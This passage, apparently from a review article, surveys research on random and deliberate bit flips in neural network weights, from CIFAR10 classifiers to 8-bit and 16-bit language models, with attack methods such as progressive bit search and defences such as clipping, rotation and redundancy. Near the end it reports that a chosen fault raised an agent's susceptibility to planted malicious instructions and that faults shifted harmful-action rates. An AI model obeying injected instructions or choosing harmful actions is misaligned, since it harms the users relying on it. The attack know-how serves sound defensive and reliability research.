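This success rate seems to conflict with the earlier belief that networks tolerate random memory errors. Hong and colleagues cite a study for that belief, which they summarize as finding that a CIFAR10 classifier lost at most 5% of its accuracy with up to 2,600 of its 2.5 million parameters corrupted at random. By Hong and colleagues' own counts, 2,600 random flips in an FP32 network of that size should hit about 38 damaging bits.

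In the study, *Robustness of Neural Networks against Storage Media Errors* (2017), Qin, Sun and Vucinic of the storage company Western Digital examined whether devices could store trained networks without error correction, which adds 10–20% to the space required. They flipped each stored bit independently with the same probability, much as the blind attacker's formula assumes. But they didn't store the weights as floating-point numbers.

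Instead, they took the smallest and largest weight in the network, divided the range between them into 2^16 equal steps, and stored the number of the step that each weight fell into. This format behaves like a 16-bit integer with a scale factor. Flipping the top bit of that number moves the weight by half the range, which is 1 if the weights lie between −1 and 1. No flip can produce a value outside the original range, such as 10^37.

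Qin and colleagues chose this format because they considered floating point too fragile. In their example, flipping the top exponent bit of a 16-bit floating-point weight changes it from about 0.33 to 21,840, which they write would "totally destroy" the network. Because a network has so many weights, each with a few such bits, they expected floating-point networks to have almost no robustness to random errors. Their 2017 study therefore anticipated the main finding of the 2019 study, and the two disagree much less than they are reputed to.

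The figure of 5% is also a threshold that Qin and colleagues picked in advance. They measured robustness as the highest bit error rate at which the network keeps at least 95% of its original accuracy, averaged over many randomly corrupted copies. At higher error rates the networks lose more. The limits they found differ greatly between tasks:

| Task | Highest tolerable bit error rate | With a check bit |
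|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Film reviews (one layer corrupted) | 1.2% | 1.5% or 2.3%, depending on the layer |
| CIFAR10 photographs | 0.002% | 0.1% |
| Cats and dogs | 0.0001% | 0.025% |

The MNIST network tolerates errors until about one weight in six contains at least one wrong bit. The larger image classifiers tolerate far fewer errors, and Qin and colleagues stress that more sophisticated models are more vulnerable. Their limit for CIFAR10 corresponds to roughly 900 flips in a network of about 2.8 million weights, so the summary that gives 2,600 corrupted parameters seems to overstate what they found. That is still a lot of flips, since in the FP32 version of AlexNet that Hong and colleagues trained on CIFAR10, 900 random flips would have less than a one in 500,000 chance of missing every damaging bit.

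So averaging alone doesn't explain why this study found resilience. If Qin and colleagues had used FP32 with the same number of errors, their averages would have been terrible. Averages can hide the danger when each trial has only one or a few flips. In VGG16, 98.7% of single random flips miss the damaging top exponent bits, so even if every hit destroyed the network, average accuracy would fall by only 1.3%. A researcher who ran 40 trials with one random flip each would have a 59% chance of seeing no damage in any of them.

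The check bit in the table is a simple defence that Qin and colleagues tried. They used 15 of the 16 bits for the weight and set the last one so that the total number of ones was even. Any single flip makes the total odd, and the computer then replaces the whole weight with zero, without having to identify the wrong bit. This raised the tolerable error rate 50-fold for CIFAR10 and 250-fold for the cats-and-dogs network, since losing a weight does much less harm than using a badly wrong one. The method doesn't depend on how the other bits encode the number, so it should also catch a single flip of the top exponent bit in a floating-point weight. Two flips in the same weight would keep the total even and go undetected, but random flips rarely hit the same weight twice.

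## Are models with integer weights safe from random flips?

The networks that Qin and colleagues tested tolerated many random errors because no flip could take a weight outside its original range. Many networks on phones and other small devices store weights in a similar way, but with eight bits instead of 16. Engineers convert weights to this format, a step called quantization, to save memory and energy, so any protection against bit flips is a side effect.

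### How far a flip can move an integer

The usual signed format reads the eight bits of a stored weight, b7 down to b0, as the whole number

n = −128·b7 + 64·b6 + 32·b5 + … + 2·b1 + b0

An 8-bit model stores each weight as an integer n, which represents the real value n × s, where s is the scale factor. Flipping bit i changes n by 2^i, so a single flip can move the weight by at most 128 steps of size s. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which flipping the top bit turns 85 into −43.

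The harm from a 128-step change depends on s. Suppose the largest weight in a layer is 0.5. A common rule sets s so that this weight is stored as 127, which gives s = 0.5/127, or about 0.0039. The weight stored as 85 is then about 0.33, and the flip turns it into about −0.17. The change is 0.504, only slightly more than the largest weight in the layer.

The direction of the flip also matters less than it does for floating-point weights. Flipping the top bit from 0 to 1 lowers an integer weight by 128 steps, and flipping it from 1 to 0 raises the weight by the same amount. A memory chip whose cells mostly flip from 1 to 0 can therefore move integer weights as far as any other chip.

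Hong and colleagues tested whether integer weights protect a version of LeNet5. In floating point, 49.0% of its parameters were vulnerable. When they converted the parameters in all layers to 8-bit integers, they found no vulnerable parameters, and accuracy without flips fell only from 99.24% to 99.03%. They also tried a format in which each weight is −1 or 1. That left 623 parameters (1.0%) vulnerable, including 150 in the first layer, which this method doesn't convert.

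### Thirteen chosen flips against 100 random ones

The LeNet5 result covers one small network and one flip at a time. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, flipped 100 random bits among the weights of an 8-bit ResNet-18, a much larger network that classifies ImageNet photographs. It lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. They then searched for the worst bits and needed only 13 to reduce the same network from 69.5% to roughly 0.1%, which is random guessing. (The often-quoted starting point of 69.8% is the accuracy of the floating-point version.)

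Their method, progressive bit search, needs the network's weights and a small sample of images, but not the correct labels. It starts by measuring how steeply the network's error, or loss, changes with each stored bit. From the formula for n, this gradient is

(gradient for bit i) = (gradient for the weight) × s × 2^i

with a minus sign for the top bit. The ranking therefore favours high-order bits in weights that strongly affect the output. In each layer, the search picks the bit with the largest gradient, flips it if that should increase the loss, measures the actual loss, and restores the bit. It then compares the layers, makes the most harmful of these flips permanent, and starts again on the damaged network.

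The search needed 17 flips for AlexNet and 11 each for ResNet-34 and ResNet-50. Storing the weights in fewer bits didn't consistently protect the networks. In four networks trained on CIFAR10, Rakin and colleagues usually needed about 10 to 20 flips, whether the weights had eight, six or four bits.

Random flips almost never reproduce such a combination. The 8-bit ResNet-18 has about 93.5 million weight bits, so the chance that 100 random flips include a particular set of 13 is about 10^−78. The chance of ruining the network is higher than that, because other sets would also work. In one CIFAR10 network, five searches with different sample images needed between 6 and 22 flips. But even if one bit in 10,000 were suitable and any 13 of those bits would ruin the network, the chance of hitting 13 of them in 100 random flips would be below 10^−36. It would take about 130,000 random flips to hit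 13 on average.

The search also picks each flip to add to the damage from earlier ones. Random flips aren't coordinated this way, so some raise an output while others lower it, and their effects partly cancel.

### Training networks to withstand flips

Small chips can save energy by running their memory at a lower voltage, but this causes random bit errors. In *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021) looked for ways to make networks tolerate these errors and also tested them against deliberately chosen flips. Their main network has 5.5 million weights and classifies CIFAR10 images. At eight bits per weight, a bit error rate of 1% means about 440,000 flips.

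Integer storage offers little protection from random flips if the scale factor is badly chosen. In one study, a bit error rate of 0.05% reduced accuracy to 14% when the whole network shared one scale, but accuracy stayed at 94.5% when each layer had its own. A shared scale has to fit the largest weight anywhere in the network, so flipping the top bit of a weight in a layer of small weights causes an error far larger than the other weights in that layer.

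Stutz and colleagues then added weight clipping, which keeps every weight within a narrow range, such as −0.1 to 0.1, throughout training. Clipping shrinks the correct values along with the errors, so it doesn't improve the relative error. They argue that it helps because training rewards confident answers, which require large outputs. If no weight can be large, the network has to use many weights to produce those outputs, so an error in any one weight matters less.

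If this explanation is right, training a network to be less confident should weaken the protection. In a test, setting the training target for the correct category to 90% did weaken it. At a bit error rate of 1%, the network's error rose from 13% to 29%.

Their other method is random-bit-error training. In each training step, the network processes a batch of images once with its correct weights and once with randomly flipped bits, and learns from both results. The flips are new each time, which matters because a network trained on one fixed pattern of flips misclassified 7.4% of images under that pattern but 61.6% under random patterns with the same bit error rate.

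The table shows average CIFAR10 accuracy over 50 random patterns:

| Network | No flips | 0.5% of bits flipped | 1% | 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, neither method | 95.7% | 88.7% | 68.0% | 31.4% |
| 8-bit, clipping | 95.2% | 93.1% | 91.1% | 87.8% |
| 8-bit, clipping and random-error training | 95.1% | 93.6% | 92.6% | 91.4% |
| 4-bit, clipping | 94.7% | 92.3% | 89.4% | 84.2% |
| 4-bit, clipping and random-error training | 94.6% | 93.0% | 91.7% | 90.2% |

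For the chosen flips, Stutz and colleagues assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the network and took the worst result from 80 attempts. They also trained one network on chosen flips. The networks in this comparison used tighter clipping, between −0.05 and 0.05:

| 8-bit network | 160 chosen flips | 320 | 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 8.8% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Clipping | 79.5% | 39.2% | 16.1% |
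| Clipping and random-error training | 85.3% | 66.1% | 19.6% |
| Clipping and chosen-error training | 84.8% | 73.8% | 22.6% |

Stutz and colleagues conclude that robustness to random flips and robustness to chosen ones are "aligned well", and the same methods do help with both. Against 320 chosen flips, random-error training did nearly as well as training on chosen flips. But with the tighter clipping, the network was still 92.8% accurate after about 440,000 random flips, while 640 chosen ones reduced it to 16.1%. A good result with random errors therefore doesn't show that a network can resist a precise attacker.

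The benefit also depends on the task. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs, random-error training lowered accuracy from 62.6% to 57.7% before any bits were flipped. It made the network slightly less accurate after 80 chosen flips and somewhat more accurate after 160. After 240, the network was useless with or without this training.

### The values that stay in high precision

Stutz and colleagues stored every parameter as a low-precision integer. Widely used software typically converts the weights to eight bits but keeps a few other values, mainly the biases, in 32 bits because rounding them would reduce accuracy.

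The chip multiplies 8-bit weights by 8-bit activations, sums the products as a 32-bit integer, and adds the bias, which is also a 32-bit integer. One step of this integer equals the weight scale times the activation scale. With the weight scale of 0.0039 from above and activations between 0 and 6 in 255 steps, that is about 0.00009. Flipping bit 16 of the bias changes it by 2^16 steps, or about 6, which is the entire range of the activations. Flipping the top bit changes it by about 199,000. In this example, flipping any one of the upper 16 bits of a bias can therefore push a neuron to one end of its range for most or all inputs.

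Abumandour (2024), in *Resilient Neural Networks at the Edge*, flipped every bit, one at a time, in three small 8-bit networks. Nearly all flips did little, but in a few short stretches of memory, flipping a single bit could make a network perform worse than guessing. These stretches held the high-precision values, which probably explains why Hong and colleagues found no serious vulnerability in LeNet5 after converting the parameters in all layers to eight bits.

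Abumandour also flipped 16 random bits within the high-precision values of six networks and counted how often relative accuracy fell by at least 10%. His figures allow a rough estimate of the risk from a random flip anywhere in the model. If 16 flips do damage in a fraction c of runs, each one does damage with a chance of about 1 − (1 − c)^(1/16). Multiplying this by the high-precision share of the model gives the chance for a random flip. For the FP32 versions, the table divides Abumandour's share of vulnerable parameters by 32:

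| Network | High-precision share of 8-bit model | Chance of damage per flip, FP32 | Chance of damage per flip, 8-bit | Flips for an even chance, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-CNN (spoken keywords) | 4.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% | about 50 |
| ResNet-8 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.5% | about 140 |
| AutoEncoder (machine noises) | 2.4% | 2.0% | 0.3% | about 200 |
| MobileNetV1 | 3.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% | about 300 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.07% | about 1,000 |
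| ResNet-50 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 0.006% | about 12,000 |

These estimates ignore damage from flips in the 8-bit weights and treat each flip as acting alone, although several may do damage together. Still, they fit Abumandour's observation that DS-CNN began to fail after about 40 random flips. Quantization lowers the risk per flip more than a hundredfold for ResNet-50 but barely at all for DS-CNN. An 8-bit model also takes up about a quarter as much memory as the unquantized model, so fewer random flips hit it.

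*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, a later study by Abumandour et al., shows the same pattern. After up to 64 random flips anywhere in the parameters, median accuracy was virtually unchanged in five of six 8-bit image and audio networks. The exception, DS-CNN, had the largest share of high-precision bits (9.7%) and fell to chance accuracy in 33.4% of runs. In ResNet18, the median accuracy loss from a single random flip was 75 percentage points in a high-precision value and zero in an 8-bit weight.

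The vulnerable values take up so little space that storing extra copies of them is practical. Abumandour stored three copies of each and used the majority value, which added at most 8.2% to a model's size and on average 0.3% to its running time. With 32 random flips spread over the three copies, the share of DS-CNN runs that were damaged fell from 100% to 0.4%. The copies don't protect the ordinary weights, so they wouldn't stop a progressive bit search.

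#### Scale factors and smaller formats

Scale factors are another possible weak point, since they are usually floating-point numbers and each one applies to many weights. If the top exponent bit of an FP16 scale flips from 0 to 1, every weight that uses it becomes 65,536 times larger. But when a whole layer shares one scale, a random flip will almost never hit a scale. ResNet-18 has about 20 such layers, so its scales would take up only a few hundred bits, compared with 93.5 million for its weights.

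Some formats for language models instead give each small block of weights its own scale. For example, a block of 32 four-bit weights with one FP16 scale takes 144 bits, one of which is the scale's top exponent bit. In ordinary FP32 weights, one bit in 32 is a top exponent bit. These fractions give the chance that a random flip hits such a bit, not the damage it would do. The attacks in Abumandour's two studies target biases and normalization values, not scale factors.

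Using four-bit weights also nearly doubles the high-precision share of a model, because the weights shrink and the biases don't. When the later study confined its flips to the high-precision values of two 4-bit image classifiers, accuracy fell to chance or below in 94.6% and 98.7% of runs. The study didn't repeat its test of flips across the whole model on 4-bit models, so the best evidence for that case is still the CIFAR10 result of Stutz and colleagues, whose networks had no high-precision parameters.

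Eight-bit floating point (FP8) takes the same space as INT8, but a flip can change a weight much more. One common version has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits. Flipping its top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies an ordinary weight by 256, turning 0.15625 into 40, and a random flip has a one-in-eight chance of hitting that bit. However, software often rescales each group of weights first so that the largest is near the top of the format's range. A flip then can't make a weight much larger than the largest in its group, much as with integers, although it can still turn some values into NaN.

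## Do random flips break large language models?

A large language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It uses the same kind of arithmetic as an image classifier but has far more weights. Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized language model, has 14.8 billion, about 100 times as many as VGG16. In practice, the number format seems to affect how well a model tolerates a few wrong bits much more than the number of weights does, although researchers often assumed that the redundancy of so many weights would protect language models.

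### What one chosen flip can do

Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, searched for single bit flips that ruin a language model. They assume the attacker knows all the weights. For each weight, the search multiplies the gradient of the model's loss by the largest change that one flip could make to that weight. It then tries the 100 highest-scoring flips one at a time and tests each damaged model on 100 questions. For Qwen3-14B, this took 18 minutes on one graphics card.

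They call a bit critical if flipping it lowers accuracy below that of random guessing, which is 25% on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each. The table shows their MMLU counts, with the shares worked out from each model's size:

| Model | Critical bits in BF16 | Share of all bits | Critical bits among 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53 | 1 in 500 million | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 15 | 1 in 4 billion | 2 |
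| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 1 in 15 billion | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52 | 1 in 2.5 billion | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38 | 1 in 3.5 billion | 2 |
| Gemma3-12B | 22 | 1 in 9 billion | none |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 1 in 6 billion | 2 |

In all seven BF16 models, the worst flip reduced accuracy to zero. Guessing would get a quarter of the answers right, so the damaged models had probably stopped giving valid answers. In the two models that Guo and colleagues checked, flips found with MMLU exam questions also reduced accuracy to zero on school mathematics problems.

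If these were the only dangerous bits, a blind attacker would have no realistic chance of hitting one. In Llama 3.1 8B, the attacker would need about 1.7 billion random flips for a 50% chance of hitting any of the 52 bits.

But the counts are minimums, because the search tests only 100 candidates at a time and excludes any flip that takes a weight outside its layer's normal range. Guo and colleagues added this rule because extreme values are easy to detect and can crash the software. The rule excludes nearly all flips of a top exponent bit from 0 to 1, which are the random flips most likely to do damage.

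The 8-bit column covers only the integer weights. The software Guo and colleagues used leaves biases and normalization weights in 16-bit floating point, much as in the small networks Abumandour tested. When the search also included those values, the count rose from 2 to 62 in Qwen3-1.7B and from 0 to 22 in Gemma3-12B.

### Random flips in 16-bit models

In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped random bits in three FP16 models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters and measured accuracy on 13 tasks. They corrupted a stored weight in some runs and a value the model had just computed in others.

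Without faults, Phi-3.5-mini, the smallest of the three models, averaged 65.5% over the 13 tasks. The average fell to 64.0% with one random flip in a weight and to 61.9% with two random flips in the same weight. The two-flip case was included because error-correcting memory can often repair a single flip.

The average loss was 1.6 points, but a few flips again did far more damage than that. The average is 2.4% of the original accuracy, which is what we would see if about one flip in 40 reduced accuracy to zero and the rest did nothing. In reality, the losses probably vary more in size. Huang and colleagues also picked a part of the model at random and then a random location within it, so small parts may have received more flips than their share of memory. Still, the estimate is within a factor of two of the one in 76 that Hong and colleagues found for VGG16.

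The position of the bit matters as much as it does in image classifiers. Huang and colleagues flipped bits in computed values rather than stored weights. Flipping the top exponent bit lowered Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions from 84.0% to 62.8%. Flips at every other position left accuracy above 80%.

This also helps explain the result for two flips. One random flip in an FP16 weight hits the top exponent bit one time in 16, and two flips include it one time in eight. If flips in that bit cause most of the damage, the average loss should roughly double. It rose from 1.6 points to 3.6, slightly more than double.

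BF16 should be worse still. Huang and colleagues rank the formats by how well a model recovers from a flip, with integers best, followed by FP16, FP32 and BF16. They give no accuracy figures for this ranking, but one would expect BF16 to come last because it has the range of FP32 in half the bits.

### Random flips in 8-bit models

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, used far more flips. They measured damage by perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 25 means the model is about as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely ones. They counted a trial as a failure if perplexity went above 100.

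They flipped each bit in the 8-bit weight matrices of their smallest model, OPT-125M, with a probability of 3 in 10,000. The matrices contain about 85 million weights, or 680 million bits, so each trial flipped about 200,000 bits. In a 16-bit model, that many flips would hit about 12,500 top exponent bits. The 8-bit model usually stayed close to its undamaged perplexity of about 25, but it failed in 26 of 500 trials, and the worst perplexity was 6,442.

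Liu and Chen then searched some of the failed trials for the flips responsible. They narrowed down the set of flips and replayed the remaining ones individually until they found single flips that were enough to make the model collapse. Most of the 200,000 flips therefore had little effect, and the collapse came from one that hit a critical bit.

They also ran 1,000 trials on each of four larger models at the same bit error rate. If every failure came from a single fatal bit, the blind attacker's formula gives the chance per flip and the number of such bits in each model:

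| Model | Flips per trial | Trials that failed | Implied chance per flip | Implied fatal bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 200,000 | 5.2% | 1 in 4 million | 180 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 860,000 | 0.2% | 1 in 430 million | 7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 0.1% | 1 in 2.3 billion | 3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.5 million | 0.1% | 1 in 16 billion | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 3.4% | 1 in 450 million | 115 |

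The estimates in the middle three rows are very rough because each rests on only one or two failures. Even so, these odds are far lower than the FP16 estimate of one in 40. A blind attacker would need about 2.6 million flips for an even chance of breaking OPT-125M, the easiest of the five.

The estimate for Qwen2.5-7B also suggests that the search's counts are far from complete. Guo and colleagues found two critical bits among that model's 8-bit weights, while the random trials imply more than a hundred. The two studies define failure and convert the weights to integers differently, so the numbers needn't match, but the gap is large.

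A bit error rate of 3 in 10,000 is very high. Even the DDR4 memory that *GPUThor* cites, with 550,000 flips per gigabyte, has less than a quarter of that rate. With that memory, Qwen2.5-7B would fail in under 1% of trials.

These trials left out the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens), the normalization weights and the scale factors. Real flips can hit any of these, and the floating-point values among them are far more fragile than the integers, so a complete 8-bit model is probably at higher risk than the table implies.

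### Why a few integer weights are fatal

An 8-bit weight can't become enormous, so a flip causes only a modest error in it. Liu and Chen found that the activation the weight multiplies turns this error into a collapse.

The input to a layer is a list of activations, one for each channel. In one early layer of OPT-125M, most activations lie between −0.2 and 0.2, but channel 706 reaches about 6. When a flip changes a weight, the resulting error in the layer's output is

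(error in the output) = (activation) × (error in the weight)

If the flip moves the weight by 0.5, the output is wrong by at most 0.1 in an ordinary channel, but it can be wrong by 3 in channel 706.

Liu and Chen examined one fatal flip in each of three models. Each was in the top bit of a weight attached to one of the two most extreme channels in its layer:

| Model | Largest activation in the channel | Perplexity before | Perplexity after one flip |
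|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 7.8 | 25.2 | 2,480 |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.4 | 5.2 | 21,800 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 141 | 6.1 | 428,000 |

The last figure is worse than uniform guessing would give. Qwen2.5-7B has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of about 150,000. To do worse than that, the damaged model must be confidently predicting the wrong tokens.

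Outliers may also explain the difference between the two 7-billion-parameter models. The models received almost the same number of random flips, but Qwen2.5-7B failed 34 times as often, and its outlier is 15 times as large. Three traced flips are too few to establish this as the general cause. Changing the outliers directly is a better test.

#### Rotating the weights

A rotation spreads a large activation over many channels without changing what the layer computes. If X is the matrix of activations, W the matrix of weights and Q a rotation, then

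XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

because QQᵀ is the identity matrix. The software applies Qᵀ to the weights once, before converting them to 8 bits, and applies Q to the activations whenever the model runs. The only difference in the undamaged model's output comes from rounding.

A rotation can spread an outlier activation over several channels. With two channels, it can turn (6, 0) into (4.24, 4.24). Spreading the 6 evenly over 512 channels leaves about 0.27 in each, close to the size of an ordinary activation in that layer of OPT-125M. No single stored weight then multiplies the whole outlier, so one flip can do much less damage. Liu and Chen spread the most extreme channels the furthest and mix the others less, which saves computation.

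With the rotation, none of the four larger models failed in 1,000 random trials each. For three of them, this result is weak evidence on its own because they had failed only once or twice without the rotation. The drop from 34 failures to none in Qwen2.5-7B is convincing, and so is the drop in the worst perplexity, which fell from 934 to 6.4 in Llama-2-7B, barely above the normal value. QuaRot, an existing rotation that engineers use to make quantization more accurate, did just as well against random flips, so some deployed models may already have this protection by accident.

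The rotation helps a lot against chosen flips but doesn't protect completely. Progressive bit search, the method that ruined 8-bit image classifiers, needed 2 to 18 flips to push the eight unprotected language models above a perplexity of 100. With the rotation, it needed 79 flips for OPT-125M and 99 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The other six models were still below that perplexity after 100 flips, the most that Liu and Chen tried. The rotation made prompt processing 5–14% slower and token generation up to 10% slower in the models they timed.

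A defence against a few chosen flips may not work against many random ones. Liu and Chen also tested RADAR, which keeps a checksum for each group of 512 weights and suppresses any group whose checksum no longer matches. At their bit error rate, about 70% of the groups contain at least one flip, so RADAR suppressed much of the model. All four models failed in every trial with RADAR, although they had nearly always survived without any defence.

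### Does size protect?

The answer depends on whether a larger model receives the same number of flips or the same rate of flips. An attacker may be limited to ten flips regardless of the model's size, but at a fixed memory error rate, a model ten times as large receives ten times as many flips.

In Liu and Chen's 8-bit trials, the implied number of fatal bits didn't grow steadily with model size. If that holds generally, a larger model is safer against a fixed number of flips, because each flip is less likely to hit a fatal bit. Size would make no difference at a fixed error rate, because a larger model would also get proportionally more flips.

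Floating-point models are different because every weight has a top exponent bit, so the number of dangerous bits should grow with the model. A larger model would be no safer against a fixed number of flips, and it would be more likely to break at a fixed rate of flips per gigabyte. If memory had one flip per gigabyte and each flip had a one in 40 chance of being catastrophic, Phi-3.5-mini, which takes up 7.6 GB in FP16, would break about 18% of the time. A model with 70 billion parameters, which takes up 140 GB, would break about 97% of the time. These figures are only an illustration, because no experiment has established that the chance per flip stays the same at that size.

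Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, report the widest comparison of model sizes, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, with 50 to 10,000 flips. They don't say whether these flips were random. Their general set-up flips bits selected by a search and uses random bits as controls, and the difference is large. In one comparison, accuracy averaged 57.3% with the random bits and 5.2% with one group of selected bits. The size results therefore can't serve as evidence about blind attackers.

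After 5,000 flips, the smallest model was 4.8% accurate and the largest 58.4%. Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to the redundancy of large models. But the flips were about 47 times sparser in the largest model than in the smallest, so the comparison can't show whether large models cope better at the same error rate. The documentation is also poor. For example, the text gives a figure for the output layer that the accompanying table lists for a different part of the model.

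Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, injected random faults into the instructions that a graphics chip executes rather than into stored weights. They compared a smaller and a larger model from each of three families, all with at most 3.2 billion parameters. In each family, a single fault was less likely to cause a visible failure in the larger model. But when they counted only faults that had already corrupted part of the calculation, the larger Llama model was about 15% more vulnerable than the smaller one.

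Extra weights protect a model more clearly when it rarely uses them. A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and activates only a few for each token. Huang and colleagues compared Phi-3.5-MoE, which has 41.9 billion parameters, with the much smaller Phi-3.5-mini. A random flip in a weight lowered the larger model's score by 0.7 points on school science questions and 1.5 points on yes-or-no questions, compared with 1.4 and 2.3 points for the smaller model. Only 20–30% of the experts were active on these tasks, so many flips landed in weights that played no part in the answer. A single flip can still do severe damage if it hits the small component that selects the experts.

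### Gibberish or plausible mistakes?

A damaged model can crash, produce gibberish, or give fluent but wrong answers. Operators can notice a crash or gibberish and reload the model, but fluent wrong answers could go unnoticed for much longer.

In the instruction-level tests, one random fault led to a crash or a changed output in 21.7% of runs on average, and eight faults did so in 85.6%. With more faults, crashes became much more common than silent wrong outputs, probably because many programs stopped before finishing an answer. Chai and colleagues attribute most of these crashes to illegal memory accesses, which occur when a fault corrupts an address. A flipped weight can't crash a program this way because a weight isn't an address.

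A flipped weight can still produce invalid numbers. When Guo and colleagues attacked an FP32 model without their limit on extreme values, the program stopped with a numerical error after four chosen flips. More often, the model keeps running but produces nonsense. The 8-bit collapses that Liu and Chen found are probably of this kind, since a model with a perplexity in the thousands can't write coherent text. Their random trials can't rule out subtler damage in the models that survived, because a model can predict ordinary text well and still make more mistakes on difficult questions.

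Some milder faults change the answer without breaking the model. Huang and colleagues injected 100 faults at each of a series of points while Phi-3.5-mini solved a mathematics problem. At most points the answer was almost always correct, but at two of them accuracy fell by up to 10%. They suspect that at these two points the model writes something the rest of the solution depends on, such as a number. They also saw the Chinese-developed DeepSeek model switch from English to Chinese after some faults.

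### Faults in agents

An agent is a language model that acts in several steps, for example by calling software tools and reading the results. Along the way, it can notice a mistake or act on it. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 218 tasks, with more than 2,400 fault-free runs and more than 4,300 faulted ones. In each faulted run, they flipped two random bits in one random weight and left it corrupted until the run ended.

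They recorded two obvious kinds of error on AgentDojo, a test of agents that use tools. One is a malformed tool call, which the tool can't process. The other is what they call a token storm, in which the model repeats a single token until it reaches its output limit.

| Model | Token storms | Malformed tool calls | Task completed despite a malformed call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.3% | 11.0% | 24.4% |
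| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.3% | 61.4% | 25.9% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 4.8% | 2.3% | 3.3% |

These models are several times larger than the three that Huang and colleagues studied, yet two flips could still reduce them to repeating one token. In a 16-bit format, two random flips in a weight include the top exponent bit 12.5% of the time, which is close to the storm rate for Qwen3.6-27B. The other two rates are much lower, so if those models use a 16-bit format, many flips of that bit must be harmless. The 61.4% for Qwen3.8-27B is so high that the model probably also makes malformed calls without any fault. Rubey and colleagues describe the middle column once as a share of runs and once as a share of tool calls, so it's unclear which it measures.

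Some agents recovered from a malformed call. They detected that the intended change hadn't happened, or compared the call with the tool's specification, and then tried again. None recovered from a token storm, partly because AgentDojo ends a run when the model makes no progress.

Faults also made the agents more expensive to run. On HomeBench, a test with smart-home commands, the average output grew by 51%, though accuracy fell only from 75.6% to 71.4%. In Rubey and colleagues' breakdown, runs with token storms account for 96% of the additional output across the three benchmarks, and in AgentDojo none of those runs recovered. This suggests that recovery is not the main cause of the extra cost, although Rubey and colleagues attribute it to recovery.

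The fluent mistakes are more worrying because the output looks normal. In some runs the agent called the right tool in the right format but misread a number, changed a transaction without justification or escalated a problem to the wrong place. Rubey and colleagues give examples of these errors but do not say how common they are.

Rubey and colleagues also checked whether random faults make agents less safe. They used AgentDojo, which plants malicious instructions in the material that an agent reads. On average, faults changed the share of successful attacks by less than two percentage points in each model. But when they repeated the whole test with one fault that had already led to a successful attack, the success rate rose from 31% to 43% overall, and from 57% to 92% in tasks involving the messaging service Slack. The agent still did its ordinary tasks as well as before, so an operator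 who checked only task performance would have missed the change. This result shows that a random flip can weaken an agent's defences, but they picked the fault for its effect, so it doesn't show how often that happens.

The third benchmark puts agents in situations where they might choose a harmful action. Qwen3.6-27B chose one in 42.2% of runs with faults, compared with 33.3% without, while the rates for the other two models fell slightly. The fault-free rates are all multiples of 1/18, so they may come from as few as 18 runs per model, and differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Rubey and colleagues call for more rigorous statistics to separate the effects of faults from normal variation between runs.

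## How much does partial control over the flip add?

Most demonstrated attacks fall between fully blind and fully precise. The attacker usually controls one feature of the flip, such as its position within a number, or knows part of the model, and leaves the rest to chance. How much this helps depends mostly on the number format.

### Choosing the bit or choosing the weight

In VGG16 with FP32 weights, an attacker who always hits the top exponent bit of an unknown weight does damage 42.1% of the time, compared with 1.32% for a blind attacker. The difference is a factor of 32 because Hong and colleagues count one dangerous bit in each 32-bit weight. The same figures also give the value of the opposite skill, which is picking a vulnerable weight without controlling which of its bits flips:

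| What the attacker chooses | Chance of damage per flip | Flips for an even chance | Flips for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.32% | 53 | 226 |
| The weight | 3.1% | 22 | 95 |
| The bit position | 42.1% | 2 | 6 |
| Both | 100% | 1 | 1 |

In FP32, choosing the bit position multiplies the chance of serious damage by 32, while choosing the weight multiplies it by only 2.4. Keeping the weights secret therefore does little to protect the network from an attacker with a memory cell that flips the right bit position, since using it takes no knowledge of the model. In FP16 and BF16, choosing the position multiplies the chance by 16, because a blind flip is twice as likely to hit the top exponent bit as in FP32.

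With 8-bit integer weights, the choice of weight matters far more than the choice of bit. Each weight has only eight bits, so always hitting the best one can raise the chance that a flip does serious damage at most eightfold, and that chance is tiny to begin with. The 13 flips that ruined an 8-bit ResNet-18 worked because the search had picked the right weights.

Nearly all the power of a sign-bit attack also comes from choosing the weight. Galil and colleagues argue that sign bits suit hardware attacks because the sign is always at the same place in a number, and such attacks often hit the same position in many weights. But random sign flips rarely do damage even in large numbers, while one or two chosen ones can ruin a network.

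An attacker can also do much more damage to an 8-bit model by steering flips into its few high-precision values, which are far more fragile than the 8-bit weights. The attacker needs to know where those values are stored, but not what they are.

### GPUHammer

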